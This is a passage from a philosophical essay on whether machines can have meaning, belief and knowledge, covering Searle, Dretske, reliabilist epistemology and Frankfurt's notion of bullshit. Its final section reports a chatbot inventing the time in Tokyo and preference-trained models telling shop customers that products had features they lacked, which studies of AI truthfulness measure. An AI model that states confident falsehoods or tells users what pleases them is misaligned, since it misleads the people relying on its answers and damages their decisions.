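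In *Computationalism*, Dietrich (1990) argues that *if* thinking is the computation of functions, then computers have states that are about things just as people do, and such states are almost commonplace. He doesn't claim to have shown that thinking is computation. He also doesn't want every object to count as a computer, but admits that it isn't clear how to exclude, say, a cyclist pumping up a tyre, who could be described as computing the ideal gas law. He does hold that a machine that finds 4 × 7 by adding up four sevens multiplies, while one that looks the answer up in a stored table doesn't, because something else had to work out the products first. That distinction is sensible, but it concerns which function a device computes, and Searle would ask why either machine's "28" is about a number at all.

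The *robot reply* holds that if engineers put the computer in a robot with a television camera and limbs, its symbols for hamburgers would have the causal connection to actual hamburgers that the Chinese system lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to a thing because of how the thing causes uses of the word.

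Searle points out that the reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back move its legs, but he knows neither fact and keeps following the rules. He concludes that the robot has no thoughts about anything.

The man's ignorance is weaker evidence against understanding in the robot than it was in the room. According to a causal theory, the robot's symbol is about hamburgers if hamburgers cause it in the right way. The man passing it along needn't know this, just as a nerve fibre carries a signal without knowing what is pressing on the skin. His ignorance shows only that he himself doesn't understand. Whether the robot does depends on whether causal connections can give symbols meaning and, if so, what kind of connections are needed.

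### Dretske's dog and doorbell

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that computers lack something essential, but he looked for it in the connections between symbols and the world. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) distinguishes what people do with an instrument from what the instrument does. A shopkeeper adds up a bill with a calculator, but the calculator moves electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers. In Dretske's view, it therefore doesn't even do arithmetic. He holds that symbols are information only if they matter to the thing handling them.

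A year earlier, in the lecture "Machines and the Mental", Dretske had put the point in terms of causes. Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* quotes and criticizes the central passages. In Dretske's example, a police dog wags its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. A state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near, and in that sense the state means that marijuana is present. The state makes the tail move, but Dretske denies that it does so because of what it means: "it isn't this content that wags the tail". He says that when he smells marijuana and wags a finger, the meaning of his state does help to explain the movement.

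Dretske thought that the meaning of a computer's symbols does not explain what the computer does, just as the meaning of a letter does not explain how far it pushes down a kitchen scale. Only the letter's weight explains that, so a love letter and a letter of dismissal that weigh the same push the scale down equally far.

He then had to explain how a meaning could cause anything, and he used a doorbell as his example. The bell rings when someone is at the door, and this correlation makes the ringing mean that someone is there. A person who has experienced the correlation gets up when she hears the bell, and without that experience she might have stayed in her chair. So the correlation that gives the ringing its meaning is also part of why she gets up.

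Beckermann replies that this explanation fits dogs just as well. His example is Hasso, a dog whose owner rings a bell whenever there is a full bowl in the kitchen. Hasso learns to run to the kitchen when he hears the bell because of the same sort of correlation. Beckermann also doubts that a signal's actual meaning moves anyone. If the owner decides to ring the bell only when it is raining, the bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. He responds to the meaning he has come to associate with the bell. The same is true of people, since nobody shouts "Fire!" on reading a warning in a language she never learned.

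Beckermann seems right that the line between people and dogs is in the wrong place. His other objection does less damage to Dretske's argument. The bell's *present* meaning does not affect what Hasso does, but its past correlation with food still explains why he runs to the kitchen rather than the garden.

In the lecture, Dretske also required that some of a machine's symbols be correlated with the things they signify. In Hauser and Rapaport's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005), an exchange first presented at a conference in 1991, Larry Hauser answers that his pocket calculator can count key presses and passes through a loop. Its numerals are correlated with the numbers of those events, and it is hard to ask for more, because nobody perceives the number two itself. Hauser also warns against requiring too strong a link to the senses. Someone blind from birth can know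 that fire engines are red, and it would be absurd to say that most of the words in Helen Keller's books meant little or nothing to her. William Rapaport replies that calculators think only in a weak and unexciting sense of "think".

### Meaning that comes from learning

Hauser's calculator shows that correlation is too easy a condition. In his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske developed the idea behind the doorbell into a stricter one. He wanted a recipe for thought that did not include anyone else's interpretations, because, as he put it, that would be like making candy out of another person's candy. The recipe has three steps:

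1. A state inside a creature occurs when some condition holds, and so indicates that condition.
2. Learning connects the state to a movement *because* the state indicates the condition.
3. The state thereby acquires the job of indicating the condition, and when it occurs without the condition, it misrepresents.

A rat is in a cage where pressing a lever brings food only while a lamp is on. One of its brain states occurs when the lamp is on. Before training, this state has no particular connection to the rat's paw. Only presses made while the state is present bring food, so learning connects the state to pressing. If a passing car's headlights later set off the same state, the rat will press the lever and get nothing. The state means that the lamp is on, and this time it is wrong. Dretske gave the possibility of error a central place. In a passage from the book, quoted in Egan's *How to Think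 about Mental Content*, he says that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has anything close to meaning when it gets them right.

*Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson, 1996) presents indicator semantics as an attempt to show how a physical thing could have meaning that is not derived. Whether it succeeds is disputed. *Naturalizing Semantics* (Slater) argues that Dretske's functions are not enough to turn natural correlations into the kind of aboutness that thoughts have.

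If Dretske is right, however, programmed systems differ from trained ones, a distinction his earlier arguments did not make. Engineers wired the calculator's circuits to its display, so the calculator did not learn the connection. The system that reads handwritten digits is more like the rat. Suppose one of its internal sums is large whenever the image contains two closed loops. At first this sum has no particular effect on the answer. During training, images with two loops are usually labeled 8, so the procedure strengthens the connection between a large sum and the answer "8". The sum now helps to produce that answer because of what it indicated during training. When a smudge closes the loops of a 3, the sum is large and the system answers "8", and both the sum and the answer are wrong.

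One might object that the meaning still belongs to the people who chose the labels. But people also trained the police dog and the rat, and nobody thinks the rat's state therefore lacks a meaning of its own. A better objection is that food matters to a hungry rat, whereas a training score doesn't obviously matter to a set of weights. Someone who takes Dretske's 1986 demand seriously can say that training connects states to outputs without making anything relevant to the system.

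An accidental duplicate of the trained weights, like Reppert's desert computers, would give exactly the same answers as the original, so no test of those answers could tell the two apart. According to Dretske's theory, though, the duplicate's states would mean nothing, because it has no history of learning. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, and others take it as proof that the theory is wrong.

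Language models raise a further question about *what* their states would mean. Suppose some state is active when a model is about to continue "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Since the first stage of training favours whatever writers put there, true or not, perhaps the state means only that the word "Berlin" comes next, and not that Berlin is the capital. The same puzzle arises for a fuel gauge, which responds to the fuel only through a float in the tank. The makers' intention settles that the gauge indicates fuel, but Dretske can't appeal to anyone's intention. His theory may therefore give a language model's states a meaning of their own, but one that concerns what people write. Training on a score that depends more directly on the facts could change this.

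### Caring and judgment

Haugeland thought that computers lack a stake in things more than they lack a connection with them. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, quotes his phrase "computers don't give a damn" and explains why he thought this matters for language. Some stories make sense only to someone who can feel guilt, shame or embarrassment, because their point is that somebody's sense of self has suffered. A translator who missed the embarrassment would choose the wrong words. So one can't first build a machine that understands language and then add the emotions later.

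The argument suits some kinds of knowledge better than others. Having been angry probably helps someone understand why the man stormed out of the restaurant. But someone can know that 7 × 8 is 56 just by grasping what the numerals and signs stand for, and a child may know it without caring at all.

Brian Cantwell Smith extended Haugeland's remark in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes *reckoning*, the calculation that computers do extremely well, from *judgment*, in which a thinker holds her ideas answerable to the world and cares whether they fit it. If a warehouse list shows 40 crates, a program that calculates the insurance premium from that figure is reckoning. A manager who counts 38 crates and corrects the list is exercising judgment, because she cares whether the list matches the crates. Even the bored child does this in a small way if she rubs out an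 answer when she sees that it is wrong.

A program with cameras could also count the crates and correct the list. Smith's defenders will say that this is still reckoning, because the program doesn't care whether the list is right, but they then have to explain what caring adds. If it is a settled tendency to look for mismatches and repair them, machines can have some of it. If it is a feeling, the argument is now about awareness. Hauser similarly complains that if the only difference between the man and his calculator is that adding 2 and 9 feels like something to the man, Searle's argument is about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that critics who separate the two can hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness.

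### The octopus and the replies

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the worry to systems that learn only from text. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that can't see either island taps the cable, learns to predict the messages, and eventually tries to impersonate one of the two people. Bender and Koller argue that since the octopus has had access only to the form of the language, its replies have no connection with what the islanders are talking about. Reynolds (2026) summarizes their argument and the main replies in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*.

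The octopus has found the patterns for itself, whereas Searle was following rules that somebody gave him. It may have learned that "coconut" often comes shortly after "ate". But if one islander described a coconut and asked what it was, the octopus could answer correctly even though it had nothing to match the word with.

One reply is that a speaker's words can refer to things she has no contact with. To borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something about elms when she says there is an elm in the park. If the tree is a beech, she is wrong. Her word refers to elms because of its history among people who could tell the two trees apart. As Reynolds reports, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that the natural history of a language model's words can make them refer to things in the same way.

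This is a good answer to the claim that the words are disconnected from the world, but a weaker one to the view that they mean nothing *to the machine*. The word "elm" in a printed encyclopedia also refers to elms because of its history, but the encyclopedia doesn't know anything. Searle could accept that a model's words refer and say that this is what he means by derived meaning.

David Chalmers (2023) questions the assumption that thinking requires senses. If it doesn't, the octopus's inability to see the islands doesn't show that it has no thoughts. Hauser had described a person cut off from all outside sensation who could still count her own breaths. This reply is easiest to defend for mathematical thought and hardest for a thought like "that coconut over there". Even if thought without senses is possible, that doesn't show that a language model is thinking.

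Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2026) distinguish several kinds of "grounding", the usual term for what connects a symbol with its meaning. For instance, a representation's link to what it is about is different from a link to sight and touch, and a system might have the first without the second. They leave room for a model's states to misrepresent, as Dretske required. Reynolds cites Quentin Ruyant (2026), who credits models with representations but concludes that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic production rather than the world. Dretske's theory seemed to lead to a similar conclusion for a model trained only on text.

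Nobody has settled whether the right kind of history is enough for a symbol to mean something to the system that uses it. Searle's opponents can point out that he never says which causal powers of the brain produce understanding, so nobody can check a machine for them. He can answer that they haven't explained why a system that meets their conditions would understand anything and not just be a more elaborate thermostat.

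Even if symbols do mean something to a machine, it could still be wrong about nearly everything. For Dretske, the ability to be wrong is part of having meaning. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can produce it with a calibrated instrument, whose logs and standards would expose a mistake. A model working from text alone can produce it because similar figures are common in such reports. The sentence has the same meaning and truth conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory's figure would have been different if the sample had contained 5 mg of lead.

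## The view that reliable tracking is enough for knowledge

The laboratory's figure depends on how much lead is in the sample, unlike the figure that a model writes from text alone. Several philosophers have held that this kind of dependence turns a true belief into knowledge, even if the believer can't give any reason for the belief. This condition doesn't require a brain or an upbringing, so a machine could in principle meet it.

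Philosophers call such theories *externalist* because they make knowledge depend on a relation between the believer and the world that the believer needn't be aware of. *Internalists* think the believer must also have access to whatever supports the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* traces the externalist position to the search, after Gettier, for the missing link between true beliefs and the facts.

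### Armstrong's thermometer

Suppose a person can know something only if she has a reason for it and knows that reason too. Then she needs another reason to support the first, and so on without end. Armstrong (1973), in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, pointed out that externalism stops this regress because it allows the chain to end in a belief she has no reason for, as long as the right natural relation holds between that belief and the fact that makes it true.

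The simplest such relation is causation. A man in a hot room believes that it is hot because the heat caused him to believe it. Armstrong found two difficulties with this account. The first is that a man might know that he will be ill tomorrow, but tomorrow's illness can't cause today's belief. A defender of the account can reply that some condition of his body causes both the illness and the belief. The second difficulty is more serious. A man might be so deranged that almost any strong stimulus, such as a flash or a pinch, makes him believe there is a certain sound nearby. If the stimulus one day happens to be that very sound, it causes his true belief, but he doesn't know that the sound is there. Armstrong concluded that the theory needs a condition of reliability, which makes the causal condition redundant.

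Armstrong explained reliability by comparing beliefs with thermometer readings. A false belief is like a reading that doesn't match the temperature. A true belief that falls short of knowledge is like a correct reading on a bad thermometer, such as one jammed at 20. Knowledge is like a correct reading on a good thermometer, where the laws of nature ensure that the needle points to 20 only if the room is at 20. The thermometer was Armstrong's model of how a belief should be related to the facts. He held that knowledge requires belief, and he did not say that the thermometer knows anything.

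### Goldman's reliable processes

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, kept the old requirement that knowledge needs justification, but proposed that a belief is justified when a reliable process causes it. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth, whereas wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often lead to error. The proposal explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat thirty yards away is more justified in believing it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it from far off, because distant glimpses are more often wrong. On his view, a person can also be justified without being able to show it, for instance when she has forgotten the excellent evidence that led to her belief.

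Goldman used "process" to mean a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and he stipulated that the outputs are states of believing something. Without that stipulation, his definition would sound like a description of a computer program.

Goldman also saw that a method of reasoning isn't at fault when false premises lead it to false conclusions. He called a process *conditionally reliable* if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. Such a process produces justified beliefs only if its inputs are justified too. If a clerk enters 48 hours instead of 38, the payroll program multiplies correctly but the payslip is wrong. Similarly, a language model may summarize an article accurately and repeat a figure that the journalist got wrong. Goldman insisted that a belief counts as knowledge only if its whole history is sound, and much of the history of a language model's answers consists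 of what people wrote.

### Dretske's information

Dretske gave the dependence a mathematical form in his book of 1981. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it, a signal carries the information that something is so if and only if

- the probability that it is so, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1; and
- the probability that it is so, given only what the receiver already knows, is less than 1.

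On Dretske's account, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if, given its reading, the probability that the tank contains fuel is 1. One of his reasons for not accepting a lower probability was that information could then be lost through copying. Suppose a signal makes a fact 91 per cent probable, and a copy makes it 91 per cent probable that the signal occurred. For someone who sees only the copy, the probability of the fact may be about 83 per cent. With enough copies the information would disappear, even though no single step had lost it.

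One objection is that no real gauge offers certainty, since its spring might weaken or a prankster might tamper with it. Dretske replied that we measure information by taking certain background conditions as fixed. People call a refrigerator empty even though it contains air, and they similarly ignore the possibility of a prankster unless there is some real chance of one. He admitted that this makes the standard partly a practical matter.

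Dretske holds that knowledge is belief caused by information. Suppose a woman is expecting a friend, who has agreed to announce herself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern makes the woman believe that her friend has arrived, she knows it. But if any knock would have convinced her, and someone else could have been at the door, she doesn't know it.

### What a machine would need in order to believe

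Armstrong, Goldman, Dretske and Nozick all require belief for knowledge, so none of them would say that a thermometer knows the temperature. Whether a computer could know something therefore depends partly on what it takes to have a belief.

Carrying information is not enough to make a state a belief, because a belief can be false and information cannot. The state becomes a belief when learning gives it the function of indicating something, as with the rat's brain state and the lamp, because it can then fail to perform that function.

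A belief also leaves out information. A photograph of an apple shows its size, its colour and the orange next to it, but the belief that it is an apple includes none of these. Dretske says that a computer recognizes the letter A only if it discards the letter's size, slant and colour and enters the same type of internal state for every A.

Beliefs are also specific. Every sample of water that adults show a child contains oxygen atoms, so she might seem to have learned to respond to oxygen. One can test this by showing her rust, which contains oxygen but isn't water.

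Finally, beliefs combine with desires to guide behaviour.

The system that reads handwritten digits meets the first three criteria fairly well. It can mistake a smudged 3 for an 8, it ignores the thickness of the pen stroke, and an experimenter can test it on new shapes to see what it responds to. But it has no desires, so it seems to have at most part of what belief requires.

For language models, Fierro and colleagues give a much weaker definition, on which a model believes a statement if it assigns the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. Their stricter definition, which the platypus answers did not meet, also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the statement. People would have few beliefs by that standard, since hardly anyone has worked out all the consequences of what they think. A sensible standard for machines presumably falls between the two,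 but nobody has shown exactly where.

### How a calculator tracks 7 × 8

These theories have a problem with arithmetic even if one ignores belief. The calculator jammed on 56 meets the sensitivity condition for 7 × 8, just as a working one does, because on the usual logic any claim about what would happen in an impossible case is automatically true. It also meets the adherence condition, since it shows 56 whenever someone enters 7 × 8.

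Dretske avoids the problem by limiting his definition to facts that could have been otherwise. The probability that 7 × 8 is 56 is 1 before anyone looks at the display, so no display can carry that information. Goldman uses a similar case against theories on which a belief is justified if it couldn't be false. In Goldman's case, Nelson believes a complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. His belief couldn't be false, but it isn't justified, because his reasoning could just as well have led him to something false.

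The fix is to test the method on other inputs, as Pritchard suggested for the safety condition. The working calculator gets all 81 multiplications of two digits from 1 to 9 right, while the jammed one gets only 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 right, or about 2.5 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* notes that Goldman's 1986 book combined local and global reliability in its account of knowledge.

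Dretske's measure gives the same result when applied to a related fact that could have been otherwise, which is what numbers someone entered. Suppose that Maria picks one of the 81 multiplications at random and enters it out of sight. Before looking at the display, an observer should put the chance that the product is 56 at 2 in 81. If the working calculator then shows 56, the chance rises to 1, and the observer has received log₂(81/2), or about 5.3, bits of information. If the jammed calculator shows 56, the chance is still 2 in 81, and the observer has received no information. So although 7 × 8 could not have been different, the working calculator does track the product of whatever numbers people enter.

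This repair requires a decision about which other inputs count. If the method is described as "showing 56 when someone presses 7 × 8", even the jammed calculator is perfectly reliable. Goldman conceded that almost any process can be made to look reliable or unreliable if it is described narrowly enough. He suggested counting only processes that accept inputs with any content, which would exclude this description, but he had no precise rule. In practice, the relevant inputs are those a user is likely to enter. The faulty Pentium divided nearly every pair of numbers correctly, so whether it was reliable enough depended on what its owner had to divide. A language model's correct answer to 7 × 8 is weak evidence that it has a method for multiplying, because people have written down that product many times. It would be much better evidence if the model correctly multiplied many pairs of long numbers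 whose products nobody has written down.

### The clairvoyant and the man with a thermometer in his head

In 1980 Laurence BonJour objected to Armstrong's theory with stories about clairvoyants. In one, Norman has a completely reliable clairvoyant power but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, or for having one himself. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no other evidence about where the President is. By Armstrong's standard, Norman knows it. BonJour thought he plainly doesn't, because as far as Norman can tell, the belief might as well be a hunch.

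FIU's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's* quotes the objection and describes a second clairvoyant, Samantha, who even ignores evidence that the President is somewhere else. BonJour says that such a person can be "highly irrational and irresponsible" and still satisfy Armstrong's criterion.

Goldman's paper of the year before already contained a good answer to Samantha's case. In his own example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that his memories of being seven are unreal. Jones goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. Jones and Samantha both had such a process, since they only had to take their evidence seriously. Norman's case is harder because he has no evidence to ignore. Goldman later argued that Norman should have reflected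 that if he had such a power, he would have noticed some sign of it by now. That is reasonable, but it makes knowledge depend on reflection for anyone capable of it.

Oddly, the added condition means that a language model's correct answers, if the model has beliefs at all, can fail to be justified in a way that a simpler device's can't. A calculator can't weigh evidence, so it has no better process that it failed to use. But a language model often has contrary evidence in the text it was given, or could have checked a sum by a second method.

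Keith Lehrer took Armstrong's thermometer comparison more literally. He imagined a surgeon who, without telling Mr Truetemp, implants in his head an accurate thermometer connected to a small computer that gives him thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he accepts the thought with no idea why he has it. Lehrer held that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea whether the thought is correct. Filosofie Magazine's *Een goed gevoel voor temperatuur* (2026), a set of Dutch teaching slides, introduces the case with the more familiar experience of feeling that someone is lying without being able to prove it.

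Mr Truetemp has the two things people usually say a thermometer lacks, beliefs and an understanding of what "104 degrees" means. If he still doesn't know the temperature, giving a reliable machine beliefs and understanding would not be enough to make it know things either.

An externalist can answer that ordinary perception is no different. A small child who sees rain on the window knows that it is raining, even though she couldn't say how her eyes work and has never checked whether they are reliable. The internalist might reply that what she sees has always agreed with what she touches and what other people tell her. But Mr Truetemp would soon have similar support for his thoughts, once he had compared them with a few weather reports. At most, then, the case shows that he doesn't know the temperature in the first days after the operation.

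UC Davis' *Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7, Externalism and the Truth Connection* suggests that people use "know" in more than one sense. In one sense, it means possessing information in an appropriate way, which requires no reflection. Small children can do this, animals probably can, and it is tempting to say that computers can too. Mr Truetemp knows the temperature in this sense.

### Being able to give reasons

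Wilfrid Sellars had made a more general objection in 1956. He thought that to call a state knowledge is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe it. On his view, even knowing by looking that something is green requires a person to know that her saying "this is green" is a reliable sign of green things in such conditions. A parrot that has learned to squawk "green" at green things doesn't know that they are green, however rarely it makes a mistake.

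This brings back Armstrong's regress, since the person now needs reasons for thinking herself reliable. Sellars accepted that nobody can have just one piece of such knowledge, and that people acquire a whole body of it together as they learn a language. On his account, infants and animals know nothing, so someone who thinks that a dog knows where its bowl is will reject it.

Sellars's requirement also groups machines differently. A thermometer clearly fails it, but a language model asked why it gave an answer usually produces reasons, often good ones. The difficult question for Sellars's followers is whether the model is justifying its answer or only writing the kind of thing people write when they justify theirs.

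### Two grades of knowledge

Ernest Sosa tries to settle the dispute by accepting two grades of knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which may hit the target because of the archer's skill or because a gust of wind happened to correct a bad shot. A belief is *animal knowledge* when it is true because of the believer's competence, like the shot that hits because of skill. It is *reflective knowledge* when the believer also has a well-founded view of how she came to hold it and of how reliable that source is. Norman and Mr Truetemp can have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. BonJour would deny that animal knowledge is knowledge, but once the two grades are distinguished, much of the disagreement is about how to use the word "knowledge". Sosa still requires belief for both grades.

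Fierro and colleagues' 2024 survey gives some idea of which definitions people accept. Respondents rated statements of five definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

| Knowledge is ... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| a true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| a true belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
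| something basic, which belief and justification can't explain | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| a true belief that comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| a belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

None of the five definitions makes reliably produced true belief sufficient for knowledge, so the survey doesn't show how popular externalism is. The closest is the definition by intellectual virtue, which both groups liked. But when Fierro and colleagues apply it to language models, they require that only truthfulness motivate the model's belief, which is a much stronger condition than reliability. The ratings, like the respondents' split over whether language models know anything, are opinions from 2024 and can't settle which definition is right.

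*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024), which appeared online in December 2025, applies Sosa's distinction to chatbots. Hila argues that they increasingly meet the reliabilist standard for knowledge, and so have something like animal knowledge, but fail the internalist standard because they lack access to the reasons why what they say is well founded. His example is the existence of transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections. One student might accept that they exist on the word of reliable mathematicians, while another follows the proof. Hila thinks that only the second student has the kind of knowledge that science grows on, and that chatbots are in the position of the first.

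The paper is clearer about the standard than about the evidence. It doesn't measure how reliable chatbots are. It treats their persistent hallucinations, the false statements they present as fact, as evidence that they lack access to reasons, but hallucinations are first of all evidence that they are unreliable. Hila's claim that chatbots only transmit what people have already reasoned out also looks less convincing now. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample that mathematicians found with an AI model and announced in July 2026. It refutes the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed, and nobody had reasoned it out before. Hila could still answer that the counterexample became knowledge only when people checked it. Chuma and colleagues similarly hold that results passed only among machines reach at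 most the animal grade of knowledge.

Externalists can agree with the original claim that a calculator doesn't know that 7 × 8 is 56, because it has no beliefs. They can also agree that a machine might be right nearly every time without any idea that it is reliable. But they deny that being programmed prevents a machine from knowing. Goldman cares about the history of a belief only because some histories lead to truth more often than others, and a history that includes a programmer may do so very often. Externalists also deny that a machine needs beliefs or knowledge to track truth.

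On this view, a chatbot doesn't know something just because it sounds well informed. If it would have written the same sentence had the facts been different, an externalist has to say that it doesn't know, even when the sentence is true and the chatbot can give excellent reasons for it.

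## The view that language models are indifferent to truth

In October 2024, a user asked a commercial chatbot what time it was in Tokyo. The chatbot had no access to a clock but answered that it was 3:47 p.m. When the user pointed out that it had no clock, it apologized and agreed that it should not have given a time. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) uses the exchange to illustrate a fault that a calculator doesn't have. A programmed world clock with no source for the time would normally show an error or a blank.

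According to one argument, trained systems do worse than programmed ones because nobody built a concern for truth into them. Engineers build their concern for correct products into a calculator by choosing a rule for multiplying because it gives the right answers. The scores used to train a language model have mostly rewarded matching what people wrote or producing answers that people like, so a false answer that reads well can score as well as a true one. Missing information makes the problem worse. A payroll program stops if it lacks an employee's hours, but a language model always has probabilities for the next piece of text, so it can continue regardless, and the resulting sentence looks just like the ones it gets right.

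The contrast doesn't hold for every programmed system. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, followed rules that its author wrote by hand, and it mostly turned the user's own sentences back into questions. Its replies did not depend on the facts. The argument is about what a person or procedure selected the rules to do.

### Frankfurt's definition and ChatGPT

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of fault "bullshit" in his essay "On Bullshit" (1986). A liar has to pay attention to the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A student who hasn't done the reading may put down many true sentences in an essay, but he writes them to sound knowledgeable, not because they are true.

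Frankfurt described bullshit in two ways that don't quite agree. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he says that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. Elsewhere he says that the defining feature is indifference to how things are. One of his own examples fits only the second description. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She had given no thought to how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to mislead him about what she was doing.

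In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater used this difference to distinguish two kinds of bullshit, and applied them to ChatGPT. Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing.

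Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers wanted text that reads as if a person wrote it. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether being designed to pass for a human speaker counts as having an intention, which they admit is controversial. They think the word "hallucination" is misleading because it suggests that something went wrong in a particular case, when the same process produces both true and false sentences, and they count both as bullshit.

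The first case proves less than it seems to. A talking thermometer has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths, and by this reasoning its announcement of "twenty degrees" is soft bullshit, even though the announcement would change if the room cooled. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan have objected that the account is not selective, since it classes everything a language model produces as bullshit. Few people would call it bullshit when a chatbot notices that someone's household budget counts the rent twice.

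Hicks and his co-authors could answer that the thermometer's makers designed it to show the temperature, whereas ChatGPT's makers designed it to be convincing. But that answer relies on the second case and makes a testable claim. If being convincing is all that governs what a model writes, changing the facts it has been given should make little difference to what it tells people.

### The index in *Machine Bullshit*

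Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, carried out a test of this kind. For each statement they recorded two things. One was the model's confidence *p* that the statement is true, which they took from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers when they put the matter to it as a multiple-choice question. The other was its claim *y*, which is 1 if it told the user that the statement was true and 0 if it told the user that it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

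BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between *p* and *y*:

r = (average *p* when *y* = 1 − average *p* when *y* = 0) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and q is the share of statements the model asserted. Suppose a model asserts half of the statements, with a confidence of 0.9 in each, and denies the other half, with a confidence of 0.1 in each. Then r is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, and the index is 0. If its average confidence is the same for the statements it asserts and the ones it denies, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always asserted what it considered false would have an r of −1 and an index of 0. This fits Frankfurt's view that a consistent liar isn't indifferent to the truth.

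The main experiment put a model in the role of a shop assistant. A customer could see only the prices of three products and asked about a feature, such as whether a television had an OLED screen. The researchers privately told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. They tested two small models from Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3, before and after further training on human preferences, which rewarded answers that satisfied the customer. The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after this training.

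The answers are easier to interpret than the index. The table shows how often Llama 3 told the customer that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information said | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Varying the product's features tests whether the model's answers change with them. Before the training, switching from a product with the feature to one without it cut the share of positive answers by about 76 percentage points. Afterwards, the same switch cut it by only 30 points. If half the products have the feature, a "yes" from the model before the training makes it about 88 per cent likely that the product has it. A "yes" after the training makes it only about 59 per cent likely, not much higher than the 50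 per cent likelihood without asking the model.

The trained model still seemed to have the information. Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its multiple-choice answers and concluded that it was less confused about the truth than "uncommitted to reporting it". They also estimated that its misleading but strictly true statements worsened customers' choices nearly twice as much after the training. For example, it might say that an investment fund has had strong returns and leave out the high risk, and checking each sentence for truth would not catch the omission.

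The measure of confidence comes from the same model's answer to a second, differently worded question, not from its internal activity, so a high index shows that the two kinds of answer diverge. Truth probes, which measure internal activity, would be more direct evidence.

On another set of questions, Liang and colleagues report an index of 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.952 for GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models of 2024. I would put little weight on these figures. The researchers used only scenarios with bad news to disclose, and a model that had taken in the bad news would have much the same confidence every time, too little variation for a correlation to measure much. If it also disclosed the bad news every time, the correlation would be undefined. The correlations printed beside the two figures, −0.13 and −0.48, also don't produce them under the paper's own formula, though they would if each decimal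 point were moved one place to the left.

The shopping result is better evidence, though it comes from small, old models. It supports the worry about training models on what people like. But it also counts against the general claim about language models, because before that training, what the same models output to customers largely matched the information they had been given. If training on a score can make a model this much more indifferent to truth, indifference is a matter of degree, and training on a different score might reduce it.

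DeVilling blames the same kind of training. People who rate answers tend to prefer a full and confident answer to "I don't know", so a model learns to be confident. DeVilling also claims that truth doesn't affect the score. That can't be quite right, since a rater who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany will mark down an answer that says Munich. The claim is much more plausible when raters can't tell whether an answer is true.

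DeVilling also makes a good point about how models express confidence. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident in each of fifty answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", the reader has no warning about the fifteen that are wrong.

### Pritchard's argument from safety

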